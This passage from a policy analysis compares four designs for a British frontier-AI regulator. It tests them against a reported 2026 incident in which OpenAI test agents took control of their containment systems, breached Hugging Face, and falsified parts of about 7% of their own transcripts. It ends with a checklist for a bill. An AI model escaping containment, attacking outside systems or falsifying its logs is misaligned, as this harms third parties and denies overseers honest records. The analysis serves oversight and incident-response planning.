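Everything from here on is hypothetical. The comparison assumes that:

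- A British frontier AI Act was fully in force, with the same powers and equally experienced staff in each design.
- It covered the unreleased models of any developer that sold AI services in Britain.
- Developers had 24 hours to report a serious incident and 72 hours to report a near miss, including one in which a model took control of the systems meant to contain it.
- The regulator could demand logs immediately and order a pause of up to seven days.
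- OpenAI would have obeyed, to protect its British business, and the US government would not have forbidden it.

Nobody outside OpenAI could have known about the events of 5 July unless the company reported them. A 72-hour deadline would have required a report by the evening of 8 July, two and a half days before the attack began. California now gives companies 15 days, so OpenAI could have waited until 20 July even if the state's law had covered such a near miss. Newsom's experts recommend 48 hours, which would have ended on 7 July, the day the tests resumed. Burnham's four principles, as published by the Prime Minister's Office, set no deadline.

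OpenAI might also have failed to recognise a reportable event. The company's leaders responsible for incidents didn't grasp the significance of the message board on 5 July, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or didn't act on. A duty to report whenever a model gains administrator access without permission would have been much harder to misread than a duty to report "serious risks", which would have left the judgement to the same people.

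On 16 July, Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and announced that an autonomous AI agent had carried it out. A frontier regulator would have had another chance to step in that afternoon, by asking all ten developers whether the agent was theirs. The attack on Hugging Face was over, but agents were still gaining control of parts of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, and an earlier search of OpenAI's logs might have prevented that.

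In every design, the lead or sole regulator could have demanded the logs, but reading them would have been difficult. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, used about $400,000 of free computing credits from the company, and relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, so a regulator would need records from the underlying systems as well as the agents' own transcripts. A legal notice would at least let the regulator choose the dates and questions, whereas OpenAI set the scope for METR and could redact non-public information.

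The attack came from tests of the prototype, and OpenAI didn't stop all training of that model until 25 July. To stop the attack, a regulator would have needed authority over both testing and training. Sobel's shutdown clause would not have applied, because it covered AI systems available to essential services or a substantial number of people in Britain, and only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the prototype.

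If Ofcom had simply added frontier AI to its existing work, the report of 8 July would have gone to a team experienced in information notices, and that team would then have asked AISI what the report meant. A pause would have needed senior managers who were also dealing with the under-16 ban and X. In the Grok case, Ofcom opened its investigation a week after first contacting X. At the same pace, it would have opened one here on 15 July, two days after the attack ended. Ofcom might well have moved faster for a hacking incident, but simply adding frontier AI to its work wouldn't require it to have anyone on duty who could act sooner.

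A ring-fenced unit in Ofcom would have had its own duty officer and a committee with power to act. It could have demanded the logs on Thursday, spoken to AISI and the company, and ordered a pause on Friday evening, before the first leak of Hugging Face's credentials at 5.38 on Saturday morning, British time. This timetable works only if the committee can order a pause without further approval. If Ofcom's general counsel or chief executive had to approve the order, it could easily have been delayed until Monday, perhaps because they were worried about its effect on a ChatGPT case.

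Under a statutory DRCF, the Information Commission would have been a plausible lead regulator for OpenAI, having supervised it for two years. Its staff would have had to judge an incident that, on 5 July, might not have involved any personal data. A day of consultation with the other members would have delayed the order until Saturday, when the attack was under way. Later, the Commission might have wanted the same logs for a data protection case, and the forum would have had to stop one inquiry from delaying the other. If different members led on different developers, several regulators would also have had to send the question of 16 July.

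A new body could have issued the same order on Friday as the ring-fenced unit, without approval from any other department. But it would have had fewer staff. A serious case against another developer that week might have left two or three people to work on OpenAI, and the body would have needed existing contacts in the police and the National Cyber Security Centre to be much use after the attack.

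| Design | Who receives the report | Who decides on a pause | Earliest pause | Where it would probably stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom alone | A general incident or online safety team | Senior managers or the main board | 15 July, at the pace of the Grok case | Getting senior attention |
| Ring-fenced unit in Ofcom | The unit's duty officer | The unit's committee | 10 July | Approval from the rest of Ofcom |
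| Statutory DRCF | The lead regulator | The lead, after consulting | 11 July | Consultation and competing inquiries |
| New body | Its duty officer | Its chief executive or a committee | 10 July | Too few staff |

These dates are guesses, and they assume that someone saw a reason to pause. On 8 July OpenAI could truthfully have told the regulator that it had rebuilt Artifactory, removed the shared password from new work and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Many competent officials would have asked for more details and let the tests continue. They would have had two days to find what METR took much longer to find, even with hindsight.

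An automatic standstill would have helped more than any of the four designs. It would require a developer whose model takes control of its containment systems to stop similar tests until it has shown the regulator how it fixed the weakness, or until five working days after its report if the regulator doesn't object. The runs behind the attack started on 7 July, so a standstill from 5 July would have prevented them, though it would also have briefly delayed OpenAI's research. It would still have relied on OpenAI's staff to recognise the event and obey the rule.

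A seven-day pause would also have ended long before anyone understood the cause. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that fully investigating an incident like this could take weeks or months. The tribunal would therefore need the power to extend a pause on incomplete evidence, perhaps by two weeks at a time, with the company reporting on its repairs at each hearing.

### A checklist for the finished bill

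An assignment is complete if a reader can answer these questions from the Act alone:

1. Which body has the job, and by what date must it start?
2. Which dangers is it responsible for, and which of its other duties give way to them?
3. Who controls the frontier budget, and who can move the staff?
4. Which events must a developer report, within how many hours, and do they include near misses with unreleased models?
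5. Can the regulator demand original system logs, and who will help it read them?
6. Who can order a halt at six on a Saturday morning, on what evidence and for how long?
7. What must AISI provide, and who provides it if ministers close AISI?
8. Where can a company appeal, and does the order stand in the meantime?
9. When must Parliament look at the arrangement again, and what happens to open cases if the job moves?
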